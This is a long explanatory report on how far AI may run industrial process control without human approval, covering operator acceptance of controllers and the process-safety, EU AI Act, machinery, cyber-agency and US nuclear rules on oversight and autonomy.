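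Human approval is still the norm for AI changes to Finnish industrial networks. In 2026 the Finnish electronics news site ETN reported on a market survey by Advania, an IT services company. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's network business, knew of no operational technology (OT) environment in Finland where AI changed the network without human approval. This is a sign of caution in a related field, but it rests on one supplier's knowledge of one country. It concerns network management, not the control of valves and temperatures, so it does not conflict with the closed-loop case at Yokkaichi.

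Lindfors says that customers first want to know what the AI intends to do, why, and at what risk. They then make the change themselves or let the AI do it. In many critical environments, a second expert already checks changes that a person proposes. Approval is more likely to remain meaningful for network changes than for steam setpoints approved every few minutes, because a network change is usually a separate event that someone can study beforehand. Lindfors expects AI to start with tasks where people can contain any harm, and to get wider limits as those tasks go well.

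### How controllers lose acceptance after installation

Advanced process control (APC) has long worked without sign-off, so there are decades of evidence on how controllers fare after installation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey in which APC was in use 86% of the time on average, and a Solomon study of ethylene plants in which the average was 77%. At those rates, APC is not in use for the equivalent of 51 and 84 days a year, respectively.

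The same article reports that a quarter of model predictive controllers fail within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years. A further quarter keep delivering benefits, but smaller ones, and only 10% deliver more over time. These numbers fit the high averages only if the surveys mostly covered controllers that companies still maintained, or if plants kept reviving the failed ones. All the figures are old, and the article leads up to a case study of maintenance software. Even so, they suggest that an owner should not count on the savings from a successful first year lasting without further work.

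Hours in service can also overstate how much a controller does. In *Switching off*, Boder, an APC consultant with 39 years in the industry, recalls a refinery where an optimiser had been off for a long time. Over the years, the operators had narrowed most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the controllers underneath had almost no room to move. He calls this the most common problem he has seen. If an operator on the column narrows the AI's steam range from 90–110% to 99–101%, the log will still show the AI in service all month, although it can save almost nothing. A better measure is the share of hours in which the AI is on and has room to act.

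The table combines Boder's main reasons and remedies with invented examples for the column.

| Why operators switch the controller off | Example on the column | What can restore its use |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores a limit they care about | It adds steam when the cooling valve is nearly open | Ask operators from several shifts how they run the unit, and add the limit |
| Its model no longer fits the plant | A dirty condenser removes less heat than the model predicts | Monitor prediction errors and update the model |
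| They don't understand its moves | An operator back from leave sees the reflux fall for no clear reason | Train every shift at the panel, and add simulator sessions |
| It is too large to troubleshoot | One bad analyser reading leads them to switch everything off | Divide it into smaller controllers |
| It doesn't make their work easier | It needs more attention than the valves did | Change the task or the tuning, or accept that they are right |

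Operators at Tesoro's Mandan refinery turned off most of a predictive controller because its models were poor, Control Global reported in 2007. Such problems are worse with one large controller because it is either on or off, whereas layered controls can lose the top layer and keep much of the benefit, as Control Global's *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* explains. A single AI that runs a whole unit could have the same weakness.

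Some operators prefer to run the plant themselves. Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control and recommends training. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill, since skilled operators know they can take over. On her account, switching to manual may be a reasonable way to stay in practice. Scheduled periods of manual control would let operators practice openly.

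The Big West refinery in Utah tried to win acceptance from the start. PTQ (2025), an article promoting the supplier Imubit's product, reports that the refinery began with a fairly simple AI model for one tower, that staff could understand the model's moves, and that the tower ran much better within a day or two. The article advises companies to build the deepest trust with operations staff, because they can turn the AI off. This is sound advice, but an easy first success can also encourage too much trust in the harder applications that follow.

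### What each group asks for

Operators want to be able to predict what the AI will do. A useful screen would show the AI's next planned actions, the limits constraining it and a warning when conditions are unlike its training data. Operators also need an off switch they can use without asking permission and a fallback they have practised using. They want to keep their job skills too. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions at sea, participants valued the support but worried about its reliability, overreliance and loss of expertise.

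Operators and engineers can disagree about who should set the controller's limits. Most plants let operators change them, which allows good operators to use their judgement but also lets them narrow the limits until the controller does nothing. A few plants lock some of the limits, so an unhappy operator has to switch the controller off. Boder sees an advantage in this because engineers then have to deal with the problem. A plant introducing a new AI would keep both benefits by locking the outer limits, letting operators tighten the inner ones, and recording each change and the reason for it.

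Engineers want a model they can maintain after the project team has left. Oil & Gas Journal describes control engineers who move on with little handover and poor documentation, and successors who need days or weeks to find a fault in a large controller. Faults in a trained model are likely to be even harder to find. The plant should therefore keep the training data, the test results and every earlier version of the model, and agree with the vendor on who may retrain it. Where the law requires a review of changes, engineers also have to know which model updates count as changes.

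They also want a way to roll back a bad change. Lindfors asks that an AI managing a network present a plan for reversing a change before making it. On a column, engineers can restore yesterday's model in minutes, but the liquid on the trays stays at the temperature and composition that the bad model produced. A rollback plan for a process therefore has to include steps for returning the plant to a normal state.

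Managers want the benefit to last and someone to be accountable for it. According to Oil & Gas Journal, a predictive controller for a crude oil unit costs several hundred thousand dollars and pays for itself within a year, yet it may be out of service a few months after the project team leaves. Managers often don't know why, because they see little of its daily performance. Such a lapse is less likely when a named owner has a maintenance budget and the authority to stop the AI, and when the plant regularly compares periods with and without the AI, adjusting for weather, feed and production rate.

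The staffing plan has to agree with the safety case. An owner cannot count an operator's salary as a saving and also claim credit for that operator's response to alarms. If one person is to supervise several units, someone should test whether that person can handle upsets on two units at once. The budget should also include the simulator sessions and manual practice that keep operators able to take over.

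The plant and the vendor should settle liability before the first closed-loop test, because the law leaves parts of it open. Their contract should state who pays for off-spec product or damage if the AI makes a bad control move, and whether that changes if the vendor has updated the model or an operator has altered its limits. Managers should also promise not to punish operators who stop the AI in good faith, even if the AI turns out to have been right, because operators who expect blame for lost production will wait too long to stop it.

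The conditions that insurers and unions set are much less well documented. An insurer that priced its cover for a staffed control room has good reason to want to know if the owner plans to leave it empty. Unions have reason to negotiate over pay and training as well as job numbers. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last symbol of their former status. An owner who still depends on those workers in an emergency has good reason to pay for their skills and keep them in practice.

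## What the law requires of plants, machinery and infrastructure

Operators, managers and insurers can each set conditions before an AI takes control of a distillation column. Most of the law that applies to such a plant was in force before anyone proposed using AI this way. Process-safety law in the United States and Britain covers hazards and changes regardless of the technology involved. The European Union also has rules specifically for AI, which it amended in July 2026. None of these laws requires a person to approve each adjustment to a steam valve.

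### Process-safety law in the United States and Britain

The main American rule is 1910.119, from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It applies to processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. Acetone is flammable, so the rule would cover a plant with a large enough acetone column. The rule does not mention AI.

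It does require employers to have written management-of-change procedures for any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Before the change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose jobs the change affects before the changed part of the process starts up.

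An AI that sends setpoints to the distributed control system (DCS) changes both the technology and the operators' procedures, so it has to go through this review before its first closed-loop test. Somebody then signs once for the whole installation. The same rule requires the plant to document safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Moving the steam setpoint within those limits is ordinary operation, whether a person or a program does it, but widening the limits is a change that needs a new review.

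On the most natural reading, retraining also counts as a change. A non-mandatory appendix to the rule lists "computer program revisions" as an example of an equipment change. An owner would struggle to call a retrained model a replacement in kind, because a trained model has no written specification for the new version to meet. The plant can shorten these reviews by agreeing in advance on the tests a new version must pass. A model that keeps learning while it runs is much harder to fit into this process, because it changes before anyone can review the change.

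Of OSHA's rules, those on emergency shutdown come closest to requiring a person. Operating procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for carrying it out safely and in time. Plants can still use automatic trips, as they have for decades. But an owner who plans to leave the control room empty has to name the operator who is responsible during that time and explain how that person would act in time.

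Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 impose a broader duty on the operator of a major-hazard site, who must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Operators of sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances must also send the regulators a safety report showing that they have done so, and review it at least every five years. Before making a modification that could significantly affect the major-accident hazards, they must revise the report and inform the regulators. The regulators can prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

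These regulations don't require human sign-off either, but a British owner who wants to stop watching the column would have to show why the remaining measures are enough, for example with a layer-of-protection analysis that doesn't count an operator as a safeguard. The regulations implemented the EU's Seveso III Directive, so major-hazard plants in EU countries have similar duties in addition to anything the EU requires for AI.

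### Japan's guidelines and certification

Japan has gone further than either country in advising plants on AI specifically. Its industry, labour and fire-safety authorities jointly issued guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines include examples ranging from estimating pipe-wall thickness to optimising operation. ENEOS Corporation reviewed the AI on its butadiene unit against the guidelines.

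The guidelines distinguish between quality in use, external quality and internal quality. For the column, quality in use might mean saving steam without extra trips. External quality expresses that goal as a measurable requirement for the AI, such as a maximum error in its pressure forecasts. Internal quality concerns the data and the model, for example whether the training data include hot afternoons with little spare cooling. An engineer can then trace a plant-level goal down to the data. The guidelines are advice, and following them does not give a plant a licence for its AI.

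Since December 2023, Japan has also certified operators with advanced safety management under its High Pressure Gas Safety Act. To qualify, a company must show commitment from top management, advanced risk management, use of technology and protection against cyberattacks. A certified company can replace some permits with notifications or its own records, carry out more of its own inspections and schedule them more flexibly.

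For a plant that has to stop production for an inspection, this could be worth more than the steam an AI saves. But the scheme does not require closed-loop control. Sensors that track corrosion or software that predicts equipment failures may count as use of technology, and they are more relevant than AI control to how often a vessel needs inspection. The incentive for AI control is therefore indirect. A company that invests in data and monitoring to win certification will find it easier to add an AI controller later.

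### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that their systems are accurate and robust. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have fewer duties.

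An industrial AI can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists certain uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is through EU product law, if the AI is a safety component of a product such as a pressure vessel, or is itself a regulated product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex III doesn't list chemical production as infrastructure, so an AI on a chemical column would normally become high-risk only through product law.

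*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For the listed uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For products and their safety components, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. This rule is clear for identical machines but less clear for a controller like the one at ENEOS Materials, which learned from a simulation of one column. A vendor could argue that every installation uses the same product, but a regulator could answer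 that a new model trained for a different plant is a new design.

The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component. The original definition covered a component that "fulfils a safety function" or one whose failure endangers people or property. It did not explain "safety function", and the European Union was concerned that this vagueness would make too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify.

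For a process plant, the narrowing is smaller than it sounds, because the second test remains. An AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is a safety component even if its only purpose is to save energy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, explains how the two tests differ. The first depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The second depends on how the system is built and what happens when it fails. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duties just by calling its product an optimiser, and advertising the optimiser as a way to prevent accidents may bring the vendor under them.

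### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the amendment leaves unchanged, requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

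This describes supervised autonomy quite well, because a person must be able to step in but the AI can act without waiting for them. The measures should also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so an arrangement that suits a column that responds slowly may not suit a reactor that responds quickly.

Article 14 explicitly requires human approval only when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people normally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement, in the article's final paragraph, is the best evidence that Article 14 does not require sign-off for other uses. A general sign-off rule would also have made little sense for safety equipment, which has to act at once.

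Article 26 still requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. If that AI had been a high-risk system in Europe, those calls would have suggested that the operators lacked authority or did not know they had it. Running a high-risk system unattended is harder to reconcile with Article 14. That article doesn't require continuous monitoring, but an owner would have to explain how someone away from the control room could notice a problem and intervene before it caused harm.

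A company can test a high-risk system before the system fully complies with the Act. The amendment extends the Act's provisions on testing in real conditions to AI in products such as pressure equipment. Such a test can last up to six months, can be extended once by up to another six, and requires a test plan and other safeguards. A trial like the 35-day run at Yokkaichi would fit within that limit.

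### Machinery and "self-evolving" behaviour

Machinery is now treated separately, because the amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which contains the duty to assign trained overseers, so that duty may not apply to users of machinery under the new requirements.

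The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists. Two concern AI. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other is machinery with such systems built in. Both apply only where the AI ensures a safety function, so an AI that only optimises a machine's energy use is in neither category. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law.

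The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which has led to a dispute over models that stop learning before they go into service, as nearly all industrial AI models do. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that these models still count as self-evolving because their behaviour came from learning and is hard to predict in new situations. On this view, even a reinforcement learning controller with fixed parameters needs assessment by a notified body if it performs a safety function. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any machine learning used in a safety function.

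The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading. A model that gives the same response next year as it does today isn't evolving, and an assessor could test exactly the version that will run. Gowling WLG's own account of a related requirement fits that reading, since it describes machinery that has to stay within defined limits even as the system "adapts and learns". Intertek sells assessments of machinery and AI, so it stands to gain from a broad interpretation.

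The broad reading is still the safer one to plan for. Under the international guidance on AI and functional safety, a model inside a safety function must stop learning before it goes into service. If only models that keep learning counted as self-evolving, the outside assessment would apply mainly to systems this guidance already rules out and would miss the frozen models that manufacturers are much more likely to sell.

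The dispute also matters less while there are no suitable harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with its law. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, explains that manufacturers of products in a second group of categories may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none yet covers AI under this regulation. Safety logic units are in the second group, so a manufacturer would probably need a notified body for an AI version even if it won the argument about frozen models. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could settle what the disputed term means.

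### Simplification or a gap in protection

Industry wanted the changes partly to avoid duplicate requirements. An AI component that detects people near a machine, for example, could have faced separate requirements under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should now need only one assessment, under machinery law. Industry and member states were also concerned that neither companies nor regulators were ready, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The European Union itself cites delays in producing standards and appointing national authorities.

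According to IBF Solutions, four European industry associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment have asked for a postponement of the two self-evolving categories as well.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues the opposite, using the example of a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians. If the AI fails to recognise a colleague and nothing records why, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article objects that machinery makers have no binding AI-specific duties on matters such as data quality until the Commission acts, which could take until August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the article points out that standards cannot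 create protections the law does not guarantee.

The gap is real but narrower than this suggests. The AI Act's duties for products would not have applied to machinery before August 2027 anyway, and the amendment postponed them to August 2028 for pressure equipment and lifts too. Most of the delay therefore comes from a timetable change that also affects other products. The general safety requirements for machinery apply throughout, and from January 2027 a notified body has to assess machine-learning safety components, at least if "self-evolving" is read broadly.

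Moving machinery under separate rules creates a risk of its own. The AI Act's duties for a forklift will depend on a text that the Commission still has to write, and which could arrive late or turn out weaker, while those for a pressure vessel will start on the set date without further legislation. EUROGIP, which is more sympathetic to the reform, also says the reform's effectiveness will depend on what that text contains.

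### Three systems under EU law

The table applies these rules to three cases. Its classifications are interpretations, because no court has ruled on such systems and the Commission's guidelines will not bind courts.

| System | Safety component? | Law that applies | AI-specific duties start | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy optimiser on a chemical column | Probably not, unless its failure would endanger people | AI Act through pressure-equipment law, if it is a safety component | 2 August 2028, if at all | Yes, if high-risk |
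| AI that trips a burner | Yes, by its purpose | Machinery law for a furnace, AI Act for a boiler that counts as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 | Yes for the boiler; for the furnace, yes on the broad reading |
| AI safety component in a power grid | Yes | AI Act's list of infrastructure uses | 2 December 2027 | No, the provider assesses itself |

The optimiser is the hardest to classify. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that an AI that optimises industrial energy use may not be safety-related if its failure only reduces efficiency. However, the European Commission gives the example of an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although saving energy is not a safety function, this AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion.

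On a column with a safety instrumented system (SIS) and a relief valve, most failures of the optimiser would end in off-spec product or a trip, which supports leaving it outside the high-risk category. But the draft guidelines define endangerment as "an increase in hazard", and an optimiser that causes more control faults raises the accident rate even when every protection works as designed. The draft gives no figure for how much of an increase is too much. It does require the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility, and the final law's "would endanger" is stricter than the "could endanger" that appears in parts of the draft. So an optimiser on the column is probably not high-risk, but one on a reactor with no relief valve might well be. The hazard analysis the plant already needs is the best evidence either way.

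The EU's pressure-equipment directive covers vessels designed for more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure, so a column that runs close to atmospheric pressure may be outside it. The directive is also written for equipment that a manufacturer sells, whereas many owners will add AI to a column that has been running for decades. Under the draft guidelines, an add-on, a software update or a remote service can still be high-risk, but the guidelines don't explain how a notified body would assess such an addition to an old vessel.

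The burner is a simpler case because its AI is meant to prevent harm. The Commission's examples include an AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and one that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. The applicable product law still has to be identified. A burner in an industrial furnace will usually come under the Machinery Regulation, while one that heats a steam boiler may be part of an assembly under the pressure-equipment directive. Two AI systems that do the same job could therefore follow different procedures, although the AI-specific requirements should be similar.

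A provider of AI for the power grid has to consider who will use it as well as what it does. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines, the AI is high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to providers of essential services. The AI must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An AI that disconnects part of the network to prevent a damaging overload would seem to qualify.

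The official examples are less clear about systems that only give information. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, treats an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The difference seems to be how critical the decision is, but a grid company could have trouble telling which example describes its own system. The page also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, even though, according to the page, a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

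Under the Commission's examples, an AI that warns of dangerous water pressure is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps to save electricity could avoid that classification as an optimiser, even though it could do more harm. The amended Act may close this loophole, because its test for dangerous failures appears to apply to infrastructure as well as products. The Commission wrote its examples before the amendment, so its final guidelines will need to deal with the conflict.

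### Advice from the cyber agencies

Electricity, gas and water companies can also use the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that CISA and agencies from six allied countries published in December 2025. It creates no legal duties, but it deals directly with problems that the AI Act covers only in general terms. It starts from the principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. The agencies want owners to settle, before any incident, what the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and the plant are each responsible for.

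They also want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns control to conventional automation or manual operation. The plant should set thresholds for when this happens. It should also add the AI's possible failures to its safety procedures and its cyber incident plan, both of which should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Logs should distinguish the AI from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a change.

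The advice on data connections is the most awkward for closed-loop control. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, with no permanent connection back in, because such a connection could give an attacker a way to reach the valves. That suits an AI that predicts maintenance or advises operators, but one that controls the steam has to send commands back. An owner who wants closed-loop control and a protected network would do best to run the model on a computer inside the plant and let it write only to the few setpoints it needs. CISA and its partners also suggest asking vendors whether their product works without continuous internet access, and insisting that the operator can switch AI features off.

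The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions because these models can produce plausible but false information, and because AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. Alhazmi's simulation showed that such models can help diagnose faults, but it did not show that one could serve as the trip. A plant can follow the agencies' advice and still use a language model to explain an alarm, as long as conventional logic decides when to shut off the steam.

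Voluntary guidance can also gain some force through process-safety law. British regulators normally treat established good practice as the starting point when judging whether a site has taken all necessary measures. A site that gave an internet-connected AI direct control of a hazardous process, with no failsafe, would have to explain why it had not followed advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write.

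## Stricter approval in nuclear power and medicine manufacturing

The owner of a chemical column can usually decide for itself whether an AI may control the steam, provided it reviews the change properly. The owner of a nuclear reactor or a medicine factory has less freedom, because a regulator has already approved a detailed description of the plant or the process. In the US, a reactor's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is based on a long safety analysis report. In the European Union, the authorisation to sell a medicine covers how the company makes it. If using an AI would change something in that description, the owner may have to ask the regulator first.

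### Which reactor changes need permission

Suppose the owner of a US reactor wants an AI to control the feedwater, the water pumped into the steam generators to replace what boils away. If the water level in a steam generator falls too low, the reactor shuts down automatically. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether the owner can make the change without prior approval.

The owner's engineers first check whether the AI would require a change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence. If it would, the owner has to apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise the engineers compare the change with the safety analysis report. The owner still has to apply if the change would do any of the following:

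- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the report, or in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
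- depart from a calculation method that the report relies on

It is hard to establish how likely a trained model is to malfunction. The report will already cover a loss of feedwater, so the engineers have to show that the AI would not make one noticeably more frequent. Four years without a failure, roughly the record of the ENEOS Materials column, rule out only rates above 0.75 failures a year. A malfunction could also have a result that the report does not cover. For example, if the report assumes that only one feedwater controller fails at a time, and the same model runs all of them, one error could cut the flow to every steam generator at once.

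An application for a licence amendment has to describe the change fully. The NRC judges it much as it would a new licence, including whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger the public. The agency is still working out what evidence it needs to make that judgement about AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, lists topics that reviewers may need to consider, such as explainability, robustness, data quality, security and possible decline in a model's performance after installation.

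The easiest application to defend would be one that required the NRC to accept as few claims as possible about the AI itself. Bye starts from the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. His example, which came up at an NRC conference in 2024, is an AI that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry. He argues that if engineers confine such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, they can test it for that one use, which answers the first two questions. Conventional safety systems deal with the consequences, and the safety claim can rest on those systems. He doesn't think the emergency shutdown system itself is ready for AI, since the industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment there.

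Confinement would help the feedwater controller, but under 10 CFR 50.59, more frequent malfunctions would still count against the change, even if the reactor shut down safely every time.

PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) reports that in June the NRC accepted an industry's risk-based method for evaluating plant changes. The method is an alternative to the usual criteria, which may not suit plants whose licences rest heavily on calculated risk. Owners may still need an exemption to use it. An owner could use such a method to argue that a few more feedwater faults hardly affect the danger to the public, but would need a defensible failure rate for the AI.

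### The NRC's autonomy levels

In its strategic plan, the NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation follows rules set in advance, like the system that shuts down a reactor when a reading crosses a limit. In an autonomous system, training determines when it acts and what it does. The table gives the plan's five levels, with invented examples for feedwater.

| Level | NRC's name | Role of the AI | On the feedwater |
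|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | None | A conventional loop holds the water level |
| 1 | Insight | Helps people without affecting plant safety, security or control | AI reports which pump is wasting power |
| 2 | Collaboration | Recommends actions that a person checks and carries out | AI suggests a new flow, the operator enters it |
| 3 | Operation | Decides and acts under human oversight | AI sets the flow while an operator watches |
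| 4 | Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on people | AI sets the flow and deals with a failed pump alone |

The NRC's levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to advisory mode, supervised autonomy and unattended operation. Unlike the ARC scale, the NRC's doesn't count conventional automation, so a heavily automated reactor without AI is at level 0. A model with fixed parameters that runs unattended is hard to place, because level 4 includes "intelligent adaptation". The NRC calls the levels notional and says that higher ones may need greater scrutiny, but it doesn't attach specific requirements to any of them.

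Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. An NRC reference to "SI-enabled" plant monitoring therefore doesn't imply more capable software.

### Gaps in the existing rules

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. The review's report, published in October 2024, found the framework generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. The Southwest Research Institute did the work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its researchers asked whether AI could be relevant to each guide, whether the wording allowed for it, and whether the guide gave enough help to evaluate it. They found potential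 gaps in 71 guides, at most one in seven.

Many of these guides imply that a person carries out some action. The largest group covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, and assumes that technicians do the work. Others explain how to keep a control room habitable during an accident, with clean air and low radiation. If a plant had no one in its control room, such guidance might only need to protect the equipment. The researchers also asked whether operators should still train on functions that an AI performs, and whether the AI needs a switch that hands control back to them.

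The regulations themselves, which are binding, contain fewer obstacles. Most require that an action be completed but don't specify that a person must do it. A few restrict the method, including those on emergency core cooling and on metal's resistance to fracture, which call for models based on physics.

"Generally sufficient" therefore means that few rules would prevent the use of AI, though an owner might still not know how to comply. The Southwest Research Institute found the guidance on evaluating AI calculations insufficient, and suggested new guides on issues common to many uses of AI. It also wanted fail-safe designs that check the model's inputs and outputs. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, Matt Dennis, who leads the NRC's work on its AI plan, called the regulations flexible enough but said that verifying qualities such as explainability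 was more complicated.

The follow-up has started with tasks other than controlling the reactor. An NRC workshop programme lists a working group on the regulatory gaps and a trial safety analysis of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. The NRC is also working with France and Germany to develop methods for using language software in regulatory work, and its part is to classify reports of events at nuclear plants.

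The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts had also published a paper on 5 September 2024 with agreed principles for using AI in nuclear facilities and with nuclear materials. According to Nextgov, the paper says developers and regulators should address the security of AI systems, focus constantly on data and pay attention to agreed technical standards, but it sets out no specific regulatory steps. Dennis conceded that few such standards exist yet. He advised companies to start from the engineering and safety principles that already apply to nuclear plants, and to consider how people and organisations would work with the AI.

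### What Part 53 allows

Rules for existing US reactors require a minimum number of licensed operators per shift. New reactors can now follow different rules, called Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Companies can still apply under the older rules.

In its response to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) explains that applicants can work out how many operators their design needs, and with what qualifications, and submit the plan for approval. The rule has no fixed staffing table for every plant. NRC's *Part 53* also lists a new kind of operator for plants that can deal with accidents without relying on human action. These operators work under a general licence and don't have to apply individually. They qualify on a reactor design, as Pillsbury explains, which suits a company that builds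 the same reactor in several places.

Operators may also work from a remote facility. One commenter asked the NRC to let operators run several distant plants from a central control room. The NRC replied that the rules do not stop an operator from holding a licence for more than one facility, provided the operator works for the company that holds the facility licences.

The provision closest to closed-loop control lets a plant with appropriate measures in place change its reactor's power automatically in response to outside signals, for example to match demand on the grid. No one at the plant has to approve the change first, whether the software behind it is conventional or AI. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes this provision as exclusive to Part 53.

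Even so, Part 53 does not appear to permit unattended operation. While the rule was still a draft, NRC staff told an advisory committee in writing that operators would always oversee plants licensed under it. US law also defines an operator as an "individual" who manipulates the controls, so an AI presumably couldn't fill an operator's place in the staffing plan.

The NRC also kept the word "promptly" in its requirement to correct faults in training simulators. A commenter wanted the word removed, but the agency reasoned that operators who practise on a faulty simulator may learn the wrong response to a real event. An AI trained on the same simulator could learn the same wrong response.

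### Autonomous microreactors

A second set of rules for very small reactors, the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, would go further and let applicants include design features and operating programmes for remote or autonomous operation. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC specifically invited comments on this, due by 15 June 2026. According to Power Magazine, the rule could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

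The safety argument for this depends mainly on the reactor. Many of these designs cool themselves by gravity and natural convection and need little or no operator action when something goes wrong. Applicants can therefore analyse the worst conceivable accident instead of a long list of possible ones. If even that accident would do little harm to the public, the NRC has less need to know how often the controller fails. The same reasoning applies to a column with a relief valve, and it works for conventional software as well as AI.

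Bye, a researcher, similarly thinks a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable deep underground in a remote place, or on the moon, but expects normal industrial plants to keep some human oversight. The NRC's proposal is less restrictive about location and would allow some microreactors within population centres. It would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections, so fewer people outside the company would see how an autonomous reactor behaves from day to day.

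### Whether AI needs its own nuclear rules

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that the public needs the same protection whatever technology a controller uses. Bye holds that the requirements for safety, and for checking both the development process and the finished system, should not change with the technology. He adds that engineers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning model gives the same output for the same input, so in many ways they can treat it as ordinary software. A language model that is right 94% of the time would fail those requirements, because nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

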